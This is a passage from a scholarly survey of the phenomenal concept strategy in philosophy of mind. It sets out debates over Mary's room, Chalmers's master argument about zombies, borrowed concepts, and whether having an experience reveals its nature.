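Papineau made a larger change. He now thinks that a phenomenal concept uses a sensory template, a pattern that an experience leaves behind and that later experiences or imagination can reactivate. I can use the same template to think about a bird, its species, or my experience of seeing it. What I am thinking about depends on the information I am disposed to store. If I expect the thing to stop when I close my eyes and to go fuzzy when I am tired, I am thinking about the experience. Mary needed to see red because humans are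 not born with the template for it. Once she has it, she can also open a non-sensory mental "file" for the same information and use that to think about the experience without having or imagining it.

Another reason for the change was the word "experience" in Papineau's original formula. If people form the general idea of experience by comparing particular experiences, they must already be able to think about those. If they take the idea from a commonsense theory in which experiences cause behaviour, an experience without effects would be a contradiction. Papineau thinks epiphenomenalism is false but not contradictory.

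The revision solves the problem about the dentist's patient but raises another. Papineau accepts that, on the revised view, concepts of experience refer because of the information they serve to collect, so something with no feeling in it could refer to the experience in the same way. The patient who uses the file can also ask why C-fibre firing should feel like *that*. The question seems no easier than it was when the patient was in the chair, although the thought no longer contains any pain. A physicalist can say that earlier experiences connect the file to the feeling. But then the gap must depend on what the thinker has felt or can call to mind, rather than on what a particular thought contains.

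Dualists can accept a constitutional account too. Chalmers has proposed one in which the experience that partly constitutes the concept is not physical. Balog thinks this helps the physicalist, because if the nature of the concept explains why zombies are conceivable, there is no need to explain it by non-physical properties as well. That is a fair reply to someone whose only reason for dualism is that zombies are conceivable, provided that the concept does explain it.

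### Stoljar's objection

Daniel Stoljar, who named the phenomenal concept strategy, argues in *Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* that no version of it succeeds. *A posteriori physicalism and phenomenal concepts* (Telles de Menezes 2017) sets out Stoljar's main argument and tries to answer it.

Let P be a complete physical description of the world and Q a truth about experience. A posteriori physicalists have to show that nobody could know "if P, then Q" by reasoning alone. Stoljar distinguishes two properties that such a conditional might have:

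- It is *a priori* if a good enough reasoner who had all the concepts in it could know that it was true.
- It is *a priori synthesizable* if a good enough reasoner who had only the concepts in its "if" clause could know that it was true.

"If something is rectangular, then it has some property" is a priori, but it is not a priori synthesizable, because someone could understand "rectangular" and lack the concept of a property. Stoljar objects that if people can get phenomenal concepts only from experience, this shows at most that "if P, then Q" is not a priori synthesizable either. That explains why Mary could not reach Q in her room, but it leaves open whether she could reach it by reasoning once she had the concepts.

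Stoljar uses the sentence "if x is a number, then x is not a red sensation" to answer a defender of the strategy who might say that phenomenal concepts are a special case. The sentence is a priori, even though it joins an ordinary concept to a phenomenal one. He also uses it against Hill and McLaughlin, because people can know it is true despite the different rules of evidence for "number" and "red sensation".

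Telles de Menezes replies that Mary could know this in her room without a phenomenal concept of red, because she knows that numbers are not sensations of any kind. Telles de Menezes also compares this claim with "if x is a number, then x is not gold", which is a priori although "if x is Au, then x is gold" is not. Balog answers such examples more directly. They show that reasoning can reveal necessary conditions for being an experience, such as not being a number. Physicalists who use the strategy need to deny only that reasoning reveals sufficient conditions in physical terms.

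These replies deal with the sentence about numbers, but I think Stoljar is right that Mary's room is a distraction. A year after her release, Mary has seen plenty of red things and remembers all her neuroscience, but she still cannot derive the feeling from the facts about B. Telles de Menezes argues that Stoljar's use of an experienced Mary undermines a basic premise of the knowledge argument, and so cannot count against the physicalist's answer. Even if that is correct, the experienced Mary still faces the explanatory gap, and an account of how she acquired her concept does not explain why she does.

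A physicalist can give a better answer by appealing to what the concept is like once someone has it. If it consists of a sample or a bare ability to recognise something, it provides no description to reason from. This answers Stoljar's objection as far as derivation goes, but it does not fully explain the gap, because the walker's concept of the cactus provided no such description either.

Stoljar prefers what he calls the missing concept strategy. Sundström groups him with Nagel and McGinn, who think our present concepts or theories fail to capture something about how experience and the brain are related. On their view, there is a theory, which humans may never grasp, that would make this connection as clear as the one between a liquid's flowing and its loosely bonded molecules. Defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy think there is no such theory.

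### Borrowing a concept

Ball disputes the assumption that Mary lacked a concept. He builds on an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts that he was mistaken rather than protesting that he meant some other disease. So he was thinking about arthritis all along, with a concept he shared with people who knew more about it. Putnam similarly admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still believe that there were elms in the park.

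Ball thinks Mary can borrow concepts of experience in the same way. In her room she can read what other people write about seeing red, agree or disagree with them, and accept their corrections. If they had a concept she lacked, she would learn an enormous number of things on leaving the room, including that the experience of red is not a number, which it would be odd to call a discovery. And after her release she can say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know," which suggests that she is using the same concept she used before.

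Ball thinks this helps physicalists because the knowledge argument also depends on concepts that Mary could not have in the room. But if she had all the concepts and all the physical facts, it is hard to say what she learned. Alter argues in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* that both the knowledge argument and the physicalist reply to it can survive with modest changes, even if people can borrow concepts of experience. One suggestion is that Mary had the concept of red experience but had not mastered it. Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that no appeal to mastery could succeed.

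Yousofipour (2026), in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism*, agrees that mastery cannot explain the change in what Mary knows, for two reasons. First, mastery seems to be a loose collection of skills, too miscellaneous to explain so striking a change. Second, if Mary lacked only skill, then once she had it she should be able to deduce what red is like from the physical facts, which a posteriori physicalists deny.

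Yousofipour defends the strategy by distinguishing two concepts, following Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. A relational concept picks out an experience by its connections to other things, such as being the quality that people in my community call "red". Mary can borrow this concept from her colleagues while still in her room. A pure phenomenal concept picks out the quality as it is in itself, and on the constitutional account the experience is part of the concept. Mary cannot borrow this concept from her colleagues because they cannot give her the experience.

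Yousofipour supports the constitutional account by arguing that the only alternative is mental pointing. He draws on Zhong's *Phenomenal Concepts, Direct Reference, and the Problem of Double Aspect* (2024), which critically examines both approaches. People with blindsight can respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing. Yousofipour takes such cases to show that a person can have the causal link that pointing requires without having the experience or the concept. The argument is not decisive, because a defender of pointing can reply that Mary points at an experience, and in blindsight there is no experience to point at. Recognitional accounts also need a separate answer.

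The distinction is a better reply to Ball. He anticipates part of it and argues that if Mary can express her new concept by "that", she can also invent a word for it, and other people could then learn the word and defer to her about it. A defender of the constitutional account can say that these people would acquire a concept that has the same reference but does not contain the experience. This exception to Burge's point is not arbitrary, because a doctor's concept of arthritis does not contain arthritis. Still, Ball counts concepts by how people ordinarily report beliefs, and by that standard Mary and her colleagues share one, so part of the disagreement is about what to call a concept.

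Ball's sentence about wondering has another explanation. I can wonder what is in a locked box and later know that it is a sextant, though I had never heard of sextants when I began to wonder. Mary could likewise ask her question with a borrowed concept and answer it with one she acquired by seeing red. Physicalists can then keep the claim that she gained a new concept, but they still have to show that a brain state could serve as the experience that the concept contains.

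## Can such concepts be explained physically and still explain the gap?

If a phenomenal concept contains an experience, physicalists have to explain how having a brain state inside a thought lets the thinker know what the experience is like. They have to do this using only physically acceptable materials, a requirement that Levine calls the materialist constraint. Dualists can say that our acquaintance with our experiences is a basic relation that needs no explanation, but physicalists can't, as Balog accepts, because a basic mental relation would be one more thing that physics leaves out.

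Levine doubts that a thing's physical presence in a concept could explain our acquaintance with it, and so doubts that physicalists can meet this constraint. Every thought presumably contains carbon atoms, but nobody is acquainted with those.

Chalmers developed a similar worry into a "master argument", which he thinks defeats every version of the phenomenal concept strategy at once.

### The master argument

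As before, let P be the complete truth about microphysics. Let C be the feature that is supposed to make our concepts of experience special in a given version of the strategy, such as containing the experiences they refer to. Let E be our epistemic situation, which is roughly what we know and justifiably believe about consciousness. The strategy works only if P explains C and C explains E. Physicalists could then explain physically why we face an explanatory gap, even without a physical explanation of experience.

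Chalmers argues that they cannot have both parts of this explanation:

1. If P without C is conceivable, then C is not physically explicable.
2. If P without C is not conceivable, then C cannot explain our epistemic situation.
3. So either C is not physically explicable, or C cannot explain our epistemic situation.

Something is physically explicable, in this sense, if the physical facts make it intelligible why it is so. The argument therefore assumes a link between what we can conceive and what we can explain, much as Levine's test of explanation does, but it doesn't assume that whatever is conceivable is possible. Most a posteriori physicalists accept the link between conceiving and explaining and deny that whatever is conceivable is possible, so they can't answer this argument just by saying that zombies are conceivable but impossible.

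Premise 1 repeats the reasoning behind the original gap. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack our special concepts, the physical facts don't explain why we have those concepts. There would then be an explanatory gap between the brain and the concepts, just as there is between the brain and experience.

Zombies have no experiences, so by definition they would lack phenomenal concepts, which refer to experiences. Chalmers thinks this alone doesn't commit physicalists to the result above. He introduces "quasi-phenomenal concepts", which people apply in certain circumstances as a result of certain processes of perception and introspection, whether or not they have any experiences. A zombie who looks at a tomato and says "there it is again" may be using one. Our own phenomenal concepts are quasi-phenomenal concepts too. If C is a claim about quasi-phenomenal concepts,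 for instance that they have no conceptual ties to physics, zombies might satisfy it.

Premise 2 has an argument of its own. Suppose that P without C is not conceivable. Then:

1. Zombies, as we conceive of them, satisfy C.
2. Zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
3. If zombies satisfy C but do not share our epistemic situation, C cannot explain that situation.

Most of the replies concern the claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation.

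### What zombies know

For Chalmers, a person's epistemic situation includes which of their beliefs are true, which are justified, and which are substantive rather than trivial. A zombie shares its conscious twin's epistemic situation if their corresponding beliefs match in all these respects. Roughly, beliefs correspond if the twins would express them in the same words, even if the beliefs are about different things. For example, when someone on Earth and their twin on Twin Earth both say "water is refreshing", one is talking about H2O and the other about XYZ, but both are right.

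Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that zombies have beliefs. If they had none, the strategy would fail sooner, because the physical facts would not even explain why we have concepts.

He then imagines a debate in a world of zombies. A zombie realist says that phenomenal consciousness exists and that no account of what the brain does captures it. A zombie eliminativist replies that zombies are conscious only in the sense that their brains do certain things. If people in our world had this debate, dualists and a posteriori physicalists would both side with the realist. In the zombie world, the eliminativist seems to be right. If so, the realist's belief is true when we hold it and false when zombies do.

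Zombie Mary is a physical duplicate of Mary without any experience. When she leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things from other things, and she may learn that she is in "this state now". Mary learns these things too, but she also finds out what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks Zombie Mary does not, because she has no experience to find out about.

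This seems right, though it has an odd consequence. Zombie Mary will gasp at the tomato, say that she finally knows what red is like, and write the same memoir as Mary. Chalmers has to say that only Mary's memoir reports a discovery.

He supports the contrast by considering how an engineer would build a thinker to fit Papineau's original account, on which a concept quotes an experience. The engineer makes a neural state N part of a larger representation, "that state: N". Suppose the engineer then replaces N with another state, M, which does the same job. The engineer has no reason to expect the thinker to know anything different, since it will still know only that it is in "that state". But if the states are experiences, and the engineer replaces a pain with a tickle, we expect the thinker to notice.

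Chalmers calls an account of phenomenal concepts "thin" if physical facts might explain the features it describes but those features don't explain what Mary learns, and "thick" if the features do explain what she learns but have no physical explanation. He considers Papineau's account thin and Loar's thick, because Loar assumes that an experience is presented to us through its essential properties and doesn't say how a brain state could be presented that way.

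### Do zombies know as much as we do?

Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, deny that zombies' epistemic situation differs from ours. They distinguish two ways of describing phenomenal concepts. A first-person description is "the concept I am now using to think about *this*". A third-person description is of a concept that has no a priori ties to other concepts and that people apply when they are in certain perceptual states. Zombies lack concepts that fit the first description but have concepts that fit the second. Carruthers and Veillet use the third-person description to answer premise 2.

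They think Chalmers's own comparison with Twin Earth undermines his argument. When his zombie twin says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" can refer not to consciousness but to what Chalmers calls "schmenomenal" states, which play the same part in zombies' lives as experiences play in ours but don't feel like anything. The zombie has such states, so what it says is true. If zombies debated whether they are conscious, the realist, who says they are, would therefore be right. Zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does, but about schmenomenal states.

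Papineau takes a similar line, as Chalmers reads him. Papineau considers a silicon zombie, which has chips in place of neurons and functions as we do but has no experiences. He suggests that its concepts would refer to its states, and give it knowledge of them, much as ours do. This example suits physicalists because many think such a being might really exist but a zombie with a brain exactly like ours is impossible.

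Chalmers answers that people who conceive of zombies are conceiving of beings with much poorer inner lives than ours, not different but equally rich ones. Such beings would therefore have much less to know about themselves. Even if some unconscious beings could have a rich substitute for experience, his argument needs only that we can conceive of duplicates who lack one.

Carruthers and Veillet agree that zombies are badly off, but say they lack feeling rather than knowledge. They also consider the objection that a conscious person's judgements rest on awareness of an experience, whereas a zombie's do not. They reply that if having experiences is part of our epistemic situation, Chalmers is requiring the strategy to explain consciousness itself. Its defenders promised only to explain why zombies are conceivable and why there seems to be a gap.

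The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Zombies would be as unable as we are to derive statements about "pain" from statements about neurons, so an isolated concept can explain that inability in both cases. Chalmers accepts this but thinks it isn't enough, because the argument about Mary starts from the claim that she gains knowledge, not just a belief she couldn't have derived. A posteriori physicalists accept that claim. Physicalists can add a theory on which a belief refers to whatever reliably causes it, and counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, Zombie Mary would gain knowledge too. Chalmers takes this as a reason to reject the theory, but physicalists can take it as a reason to distrust the intuition about Zombie Mary.

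### A zombie who conceives of zombies

To break this deadlock, Carruthers and Veillet ask what Chalmers's zombie twin can conceive. He can think, "Someone could be physically just like me and still lack *this*", where "this" refers to one of his schmenomenal states. Because his concept of the state is isolated, he will find no contradiction in the thought. So he will find zombies conceivable, insist that Mary learns something, and say that physics leaves out the most important thing about his mind.

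The zombie has no experiences, so the isolation of his concept, rather than any experience, explains why he finds zombies conceivable. Carruthers and Veillet infer that the same thing explains why Chalmers does. They think this would hold even if the zombie's concept referred to nothing. Similarly, a child's concept of Santa Claus can explain the reasoning that leads him to behave well, although there is no Santa.

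Two beliefs can have the same explanation without having the same standing. A dreamer and someone awake may both believe that there is a fire in the room, but only the person awake sees it. Their beliefs have different causes, however, whereas the zombie's brain contains every physical cause of what Chalmers says and writes. An epiphenomenalist must therefore accept that Chalmers's experiences played no part in causing him to write about them. This is uncomfortable for such a dualist, but it doesn't show that Chalmers and the zombie know the same things.

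Carruthers and Veillet distinguish two conclusions. The weaker is that the zombie argument and the explanatory gap give us no reason to accept dualism, although dualism might still be true. The stronger is that the third-person description of our phenomenal concepts is complete. An experience would then just be a perceptual state of the sort we apply these concepts to, and physicalism would be the most reasonable view.

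If Carruthers and Veillet's argument works, it establishes the weaker conclusion, which removes an objection to physicalism. The stronger conclusion would support physicalism directly, but it needs a further premise. A dualist can agree that isolated concepts explain what people say about zombies and still hold that pain has a feel that the third-person description omits. To rule this out, Carruthers and Veillet would need something like Smart's appeal to simplicity, which has force only if the simpler theory leaves nothing out.

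### Balog's zombies and Yogis

Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, had already defended the view that a zombie speaks truly when it says that it is in pain. Her target was the zombie argument itself. She imagined a zombie version of Frank Jackson who argues for dualism in the same words as the real one:

1. If physicalism is true, every truth follows a priori from the physical truths.
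2. I am sometimes in pain.
3. That I am in pain does not follow a priori from the physical truths.
4. So physicalism is false.

The zombie's world is wholly physical, so the conclusion is false there, and at least one premise must be false there too. Balog argues that the second and third premises are true when the zombie utters them, so the first must be false. The first premise is a general principle that would hold in every possible world if it held in ours, so it is false in our world too, and dualists can't use it to refute physicalism.

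This depends on what the zombie's word "pain" refers to. Balog thinks it refers to a brain state or functional state, because the zombie reliably uses the word when it is in that state. The zombie also takes aspirin for its "headaches" and goes to the dentist about its "toothaches". If the word referred to nothing, zombies would be massively deluded about their own minds, even though they explain one another's behaviour as well as we do. Some philosophers think a being without consciousness can't mean anything by its words. In reply, Balog offers partial zombies, who have our other experiences but never feel pain.

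She also describes Yogis, conscious people who can refer directly to some of their brain states even though those states have no feel. A Yogi might think "there's that one again" about such a state. If Yogis are conceivable, so is a concept that picks out a brain state directly, without a feeling or a scientific description. Balog suggests that zombies might think about their brain states in the same way.

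This is another reason to reject the master argument's claim that zombies' epistemic situation differs from ours. Chalmers replies that a Yogi's concept is nothing like a phenomenal concept. Suppose a Yogi calls one of these states "flurg". The Yogi knows a priori that flurg is whatever state normally triggers judgements about flurg. Once scientists find that the trigger is state B, the Yogi has no further question about what flurg is. But when we learn that state B triggers our judgements about how red looks, we still wonder why red looks like *that*.

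Chalmers seems right about this. The Yogis show that a thinker could refer directly to a brain state, which is useful against philosophers who deny that any such concept is legitimate, but they don't show that direct reference would leave the thinker puzzled as we are. Balog later acknowledged that the argument about the zombie dualist leaves the puzzling features of our knowledge of experience unexplained, and looked to phenomenal concepts to explain them.

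### Accepting a second gap

Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) answers the master argument without trying to show that zombies know what we know. Balog accepts both conclusions that Chalmers presents as damaging, but says that each applies to a different way of stating C.

C is the claim that phenomenal concepts contain the experiences they refer to. One can state C in phenomenal terms (the concept of pain contains something that feels like this) or in physical terms (a certain neural representation contains a certain neural state).

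| How C is stated | Do the physical facts make it intelligible? | Does it make our epistemic situation intelligible? |
|---|---|---|
| In physical terms | Yes | No |
| In phenomenal terms | No | Yes |

Neither version can both be explained physically and explain the gap. But if physicalism is true, the two versions state the same fact. Balog points out that whether one fact makes another intelligible can depend on how we describe them. A physicalist who believes that pain is a brain state already accepts a gap between descriptions of the brain and descriptions of pain. The same gap will arise when we describe a concept that contains pain. Balog therefore thinks that we should expect this second gap and that it adds nothing to the case against physicalism.

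For the same reason, she declines to state C in terms of quasi-phenomenal concepts. A description of a concept's structure that doesn't mention what the experience is like can't explain how someone grasps what it is like.

Chalmers considers this the most reasonable response for an a posteriori physicalist, but thinks it makes the strategy unnecessary. The strategy was supposed to show that a gap in our understanding can arise in a wholly physical world. If it produces a second gap, physicalists need some other reason to think that such gaps are compatible with physicalism, and that reason would apply to the first gap as well.

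A physicalist who rejects premise 1 faces a similar difficulty. Block and Stalnaker deny that ordinary scientific explanations let us derive everyday facts a priori. A physicalist might therefore say that P explains C, even though we can conceive of P without C, because C states a fact identical with some physical fact. But if an identity is enough to explain how our concepts work, it should also be enough to explain pain, and the strategy would have no gap to account for.

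Balog thinks the strategy is still useful because it describes in some detail how creatures made only of physical parts could come to find zombies conceivable. Dualists who infer non-physical facts from the gap rely on the principle that no wholly physical world could contain such a gap, and this description is a reason to doubt that principle. She goes further and argues that the principle would be a priori if true, so if we can conceive of it being false, it is false.

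That last step isn't justified, because further a priori reasoning might show that the principle could not be false. The more modest claim still holds, since dualists have to say what is wrong with Balog's description. They can answer that the description doesn't show how a concept built from neurons could give anyone knowledge of a feeling, which is the second gap again.

Balog accepts that dualists can resist her argument just as physicalists can resist theirs. She thinks the strategy shows that physicalists can consistently accept the explanatory gap, but doesn't give anyone a reason to become a physicalist.

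### A thinker who finds no gap

In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell rejects Chalmers and Balog's shared assumption that even an ideal reasoner would find a gap between the physical facts and experience. She argues that if physicalism is true, some possible thinker could know a priori which brain state each experience is.

Her argument begins with a computer that has two sorts of file. A descriptive file fully describes one of the computer's internal states. A constituted file contains an instance of the state itself, just as a phenomenal concept contains an experience on the constitutional account. For example, if the state is a triangular pattern of active circuits, the descriptive file might list which circuits in a grid are on and which are off. The computer could compare the two files and match them.

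The list of circuits has the same structure as the pattern. If the pattern changed slightly, the computer would match it only with a description that had changed in the same way. This matching would be different from programming the computer to pair triangles with the word "triangle", which is connected to them only by convention.

Imagine a conscious person, Mary*, whose brain works like this. Like Mary, she knows all the physical facts before she sees any colours. When she first sees red, her brain compares her new state with its stored descriptions, and she judges straight away that this experience is state B. She isn't aware of the matching, but people also can't say how they recognise that a simple form of argument is valid, and we still credit them with knowledge.

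Yetter-Chappell also has to show that the judgement is a priori, since a posteriori physicalists already accept that people can learn such identities by observation. She argues that Mary* needs the experience only to acquire the concept. The judgement itself rests on the match between the experience and the description, which could not have been otherwise if the experience is that brain state. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", by contrast, rests on the contingent fact that he is thinking.

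If this is right, zombies are not conceivable in Chalmers's sense, because a possible thinker could rule them out a priori. The gap would be due to a limitation of human minds, and a posteriori physicalism would be false even if physicalism were true. Yetter-Chappell recommends a kind of type-A materialism that keeps much of the phenomenal concept strategy. Humans would still find a gap however much neuroscience they learned, because their brains can't do what Mary*'s brain does. This fits Chalmers's remark that explaining why people believe in a gap is more useful to philosophers who deny that there is one.

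Balog might object that Yetter-Chappell describes only how the concepts are built and leaves out what it is like to use them. Yetter-Chappell convincingly answers that although we describe Mary*'s concepts in terms of files and circuits, Mary* herself thinks about red by having the experience. Physicalists can't say that a complete physical description of her brain leaves out her experience.

It is harder to accept that Mary*'s judgement would be a priori knowledge. The matching process compares a brain state with a description of a brain state, so it would run the same way if dualism were true and the look of red merely accompanied state B. Mary* would then make the same judgement and be mistaken. Yetter-Chappell can reply that she is assuming physicalism, on which there is no separate look of red for the process to miss. But an a posteriori physicalist can accept that assumption and still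 deny that Mary* has worked anything out by reasoning, because she cannot tell from anything available to her in thought that the feeling is the brain state rather than something that accompanies it.

Yetter-Chappell thinks Mary* would find dualism as unintelligible as the claim that a thing is not itself. The matching process doesn't guarantee this. It would give her a firm and reliable belief that the experience is state B, but people can firmly believe an identity and still wonder how it could be true.

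## Does having an experience reveal its nature?

Water could turn out to be H2O because people can have the ordinary concept of water without knowing what water is. Pain may be different. If people learn what pain is just by feeling it, they have nothing left to discover about what it is, so pain can't turn out to be C-fibre firing in the way that water turned out to be H2O.

Philosophers call this idea revelation. On the full version, anyone who attends to an experience can come to know its whole nature, while the partial version limits this to some aspect of it. Cortesi, in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, states a stronger claim, that anyone who has an experience thereby knows its nature. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, requires attention as well, so that a bird can be in pain without knowing what pain is.

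Goff uses "the nature of a property" to mean what it is for something to have that property. To be spherical, for example, is to have a surface whose points are all equally far from the centre. Many facts about pain are not part of its nature, such as how many other people have a headache, which nobody can tell by attending to their own.

### Transparent and opaque concepts

Goff sorts concepts by how much they reveal about the things they pick out. Lewtas (2014), in *What New Wave Materialists Can’t Say*, sets out the scheme with examples:

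| Kind of concept | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The whole nature of the thing | A circle, as all the points equally far from a centre |
| Translucent | Part of its nature | A heart, as an organ that pumps blood |
| Mildly opaque | Only features it might have lacked | Water, as the clear liquid in the lakes |
| Radically opaque | Nothing | "That stuff" |

Many a posteriori physicalists treat phenomenal concepts as opaque. Papineau, for instance, thinks our most basic concepts are connected to the world by causal or historical facts that nobody could know a priori. Goff objects in *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong* that, on this view, someone who thinks of pain in terms of how it feels would learn nothing about what it is to feel pain. That sounds wrong, because a person who feels pain for the first time seems to gain more than a label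 for something unknown.

Goff gives two further reasons to believe in revelation. The first is that people can be certain about their experiences. A man who has just lost a leg can be certain that he feels like *this*, but he can't be as certain that there is a laptop in front of him, since a computer might be feeding him illusions. The second is that people can tell by reflection how experiences resemble one another. They can tell that red looks more like orange than like green, for example, and they can't conceive of its being otherwise. Both facts make sense if people grasp the natures of their experiences.

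According to Goff, no version of the phenomenal concept strategy explains both our certainty about our experiences and our knowledge of how they resemble each other. If a concept contains the pain it refers to, the thought "I feel like this" can't be false, which may account for the certainty. But containing the pain doesn't provide a description from which anyone could work out what it resembles. On Schroer's theory, the concept of a particular shade of orange describes it as made up of a red hue and a yellow hue, so anyone with the concept can infer that the shade resembles red. But the person must also match the description to the right experience, and that matching could go wrong, so they can't be certain.

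This overlooks the possibility that the concepts of red, orange and green contain samples. A thinker could then compare the samples without describing them, and the brain states involved might really be alike to different degrees. Goff could reply that such a comparison produces conviction without an understanding of why things could not be otherwise. But if every attempt to imagine red as closer to green than to orange uses the same samples, it will always fail. Certainty and insight therefore give revelation some support, though less than Goff thinks.

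### From revelation to dualism

Martine Nida-Rümelin has built an argument for dualism on a similar idea. In *Grasping phenomenal properties* (2006), she distinguishes having a concept of a property from grasping the property. An example of Goff's illustrates the difference. In a guessing game, I can think about a friend's favourite property before I know what it is. When my friend tells me it is sphericity, I grasp it.

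In a lecture on what she calls the argument from understanding, Nida-Rümelin used four premises, which appear here as steps 1, 2, 3 and 5:

1. Phenomenal concepts reveal the nature of the properties they pick out.
2. Phenomenal concepts and physical concepts are independent.
3. Two concepts that both reveal the nature of one property cannot be independent.
4. So no physical concept reveals the nature of a phenomenal property.
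5. If a property is physical, some physical concept can reveal its nature.
6. So phenomenal properties are not physical.

Goff gives a shorter argument, much like McGinn's. He says that if people were acquainted with pain's nature and that nature were physical, they would discover that it was physical by attending to their pains, but they do not.

Type-A materialists reject step 2. Russellian monists can reject step 5, since they think physics leaves out the underlying nature of matter. Goff says his argument is not aimed at them. A posteriori physicalists accept step 2 and usually step 5, so they have to either deny that phenomenal concepts reveal the nature of experiences or accept that two independent concepts can both reveal the nature of one thing.

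Nida-Rümelin (2002) offers a proof that no physical concept captures the nature of phenomenal blueness, the way blue looks. The proof uses primary and secondary intensions, as Chalmers's argument does. By her definition, a concept captures a property's nature if its two intensions coincide and match that property in every possible world. Suppose a phenomenal concept and a physical concept both captured the nature of phenomenal blueness. Their primary intensions would then be the same. But she assumes that no physical concept has the same primary intension as the phenomenal concept, since the two concepts are independent. So no physical concept captures the nature of phenomenal blueness.

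The proof is valid, but an a posteriori physicalist will reject the assumption about independence. Anyone who accepts a strong necessity, in Chalmers's sense, already thinks that independent concepts can have the same primary intension. Step 3 therefore needs support from outside the two-dimensional framework.

In *Revelation and physicalism*, Trogdon (2017) argues that the direct argument from revelation fails on a plausible reconstruction, but that revelation may still undermine the phenomenal concept strategy. It might do so because many versions of the strategy depend on people learning very little about an experience from their phenomenal concept of it.

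### Can one thing have two complete descriptions?

Loar thought that people could grasp a single essence directly in two independent ways, by experiencing it and by describing it in a theory. Goff calls this dual revelation and finds it hard to understand. People know what it is to be a sphere or a prime number, and a mathematician could derive any second definition they have of either from the first. If pain were an exception, an all-powerful being who completely understood both pain and C-fibre firing would be surprised that it could not create one without the other.

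Lewtas tries to show that dual revelation is impossible. His targets are the "New Wave Materialists", among them Loar, Hill and McLaughlin, although he notes that these philosophers sometimes write as if phenomenal concepts were mere labels. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a pain has four essential properties, A, B, C and D, all of them physical.
2. A complete and accurate phenomenal concept represents each of the four as it really is.
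3. A complete and accurate physical concept does so too.
4. Each property has only one nature, so a concept that represented it differently would misrepresent it.
5. So the two concepts represent the pain in the same way, and anyone who has both can tell a priori that they pick out one thing.

If people can't tell this, then at least one of the concepts is incomplete or inaccurate, or they are concepts of different things.

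Lewtas thinks that partial revelation does not help. If the phenomenal concept represents only some of pain's properties, A and B, and these are physical, then a person should be able to tell a priori that pain is at least partly physical. A physicalist could reply that the concept represents A and B accurately but not *as* physical. But then there are two complete and independent ways of representing A and B, and the original problem returns.

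Lewtas also considers the objection that no description is ever complete. For example, "about a metre long" and "approximately 1.1 metres long" are both inexact, and both may be true of one log. He replies that anyone can see straight away that these descriptions might fit the same log, but that nobody sees this about the feeling of pain and a pattern of neurons.

The fourth step is doubtful. A circle has only one nature, but a drawing and an equation can both represent it accurately in very different ways. Lewtas could answer that a geometer can reason from one to the other. That is true, but it is a fact about geometry and does not follow just from the circle's having a single nature. So Lewtas has not proved that such reasoning must always be possible. He and Goff make a stronger point when they note that physicalists have no uncontroversial example where it is impossible.

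Polcyn, who argues that we do not understand how properties could be identical a posteriori, also sees a difficulty about essences. Suppose that a state has one essential property and that we have two independent descriptions of that property. The state would be essentially a pattern of firing under the neuroscientist's description, and essentially a feeling under the description given by the person in pain. Polcyn objects that we could not then say what the state essentially is without choosing a description. This problem does not arise for water within chemistry, because chemists have only one description of its essence, which does not include being clear and drinkable.

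A physicalist can refuse to choose between the two descriptions. If the feeling is the firing, both specify one essence, and neither is more correct. Pain is then no more "really" a brain process than the brain process is "really" a pain, which should not worry a physicalist, because identity is symmetric. The answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the feeling could be the firing, which was Polcyn's original complaint.

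Goff also thinks that dual revelation would make it too easy to justify believing in things. Suppose an old man tells someone that a kindly spirit lives in the forest. Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not believe in more things than we need, is a reason not to believe in the spirit. But a believer could reply that the spirit is the bark of the trees, and that science and spiritual language are two independent ways of grasping its essence. The spirit would then add nothing to the list of things that exist. Goff suggests one could identify a guardian angel with a bedspread in the same way.

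Physicalists have a good reply to this, because an identity needs evidence even if it adds nothing to what exists. Pain's effects are evidence for identifying it with a brain process, but nobody has comparable evidence that bark cares about the forest, so physicalists can accept a brute identity in one case without accepting it in the others.

A defender of revelation could also argue that scientific concepts don't capture the whole nature of an experience. Lewtas observes that scientists learn about things through their effects, and he concludes that scientific concepts describe only what things do. If pain has a nature beyond what it does, those concepts leave it out. Lewtas thinks physicalists can't accept this, since their confidence in physicalism rests on the belief that science gives a complete account of the world. A physicalist might answer that the success of science shows only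 that it describes causes correctly, though this answer comes close to Russellian monism.

### Denying revelation

The simplest reply to the argument is to reject step 1. On this view, people learn from introspection where a pain is, how strong it is and how much they dislike it, but not what it is. The physicalist then has to explain why revelation seems true to so many people.

The intuition that having an experience reveals its nature is harder to explain than it looks, because the truth of that claim, known as revelation, would itself be a good explanation. *Explaining the intuition of revelation* (2020) sketches that explanation and then assesses a physicalist alternative based on Derk Pereboom's "qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis", which holds that introspection may represent experiences as having qualities they lack. If so, physicalists need not find those qualities in the brain. But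 this comes close to Tartaglia's view that phenomenal qualities are fictions, and it will not suit philosophers such as Block, who think that the feel of pain is real.

Armstrong's headless woman suggests a less drastic explanation. When people attend to a pain, they don't notice anything hidden, and they may conclude that nothing is. Someone who suspects that water has a hidden structure can examine it with an instrument, but attending harder to a toothache only gives a person more of the same feeling. A pain would therefore seem to reveal its whole nature whether or not it did.

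This may explain why people overestimate what they know about pain, but what they are missing is less clear. If the feel of pain is apparent to them and the neural firing is hidden, the two seem to be different properties, and Black's objection applies again. The physicalist needs to say that a person in pain is in direct contact with the whole pain and still does not know what it consists of.

### Acquaintance without revelation

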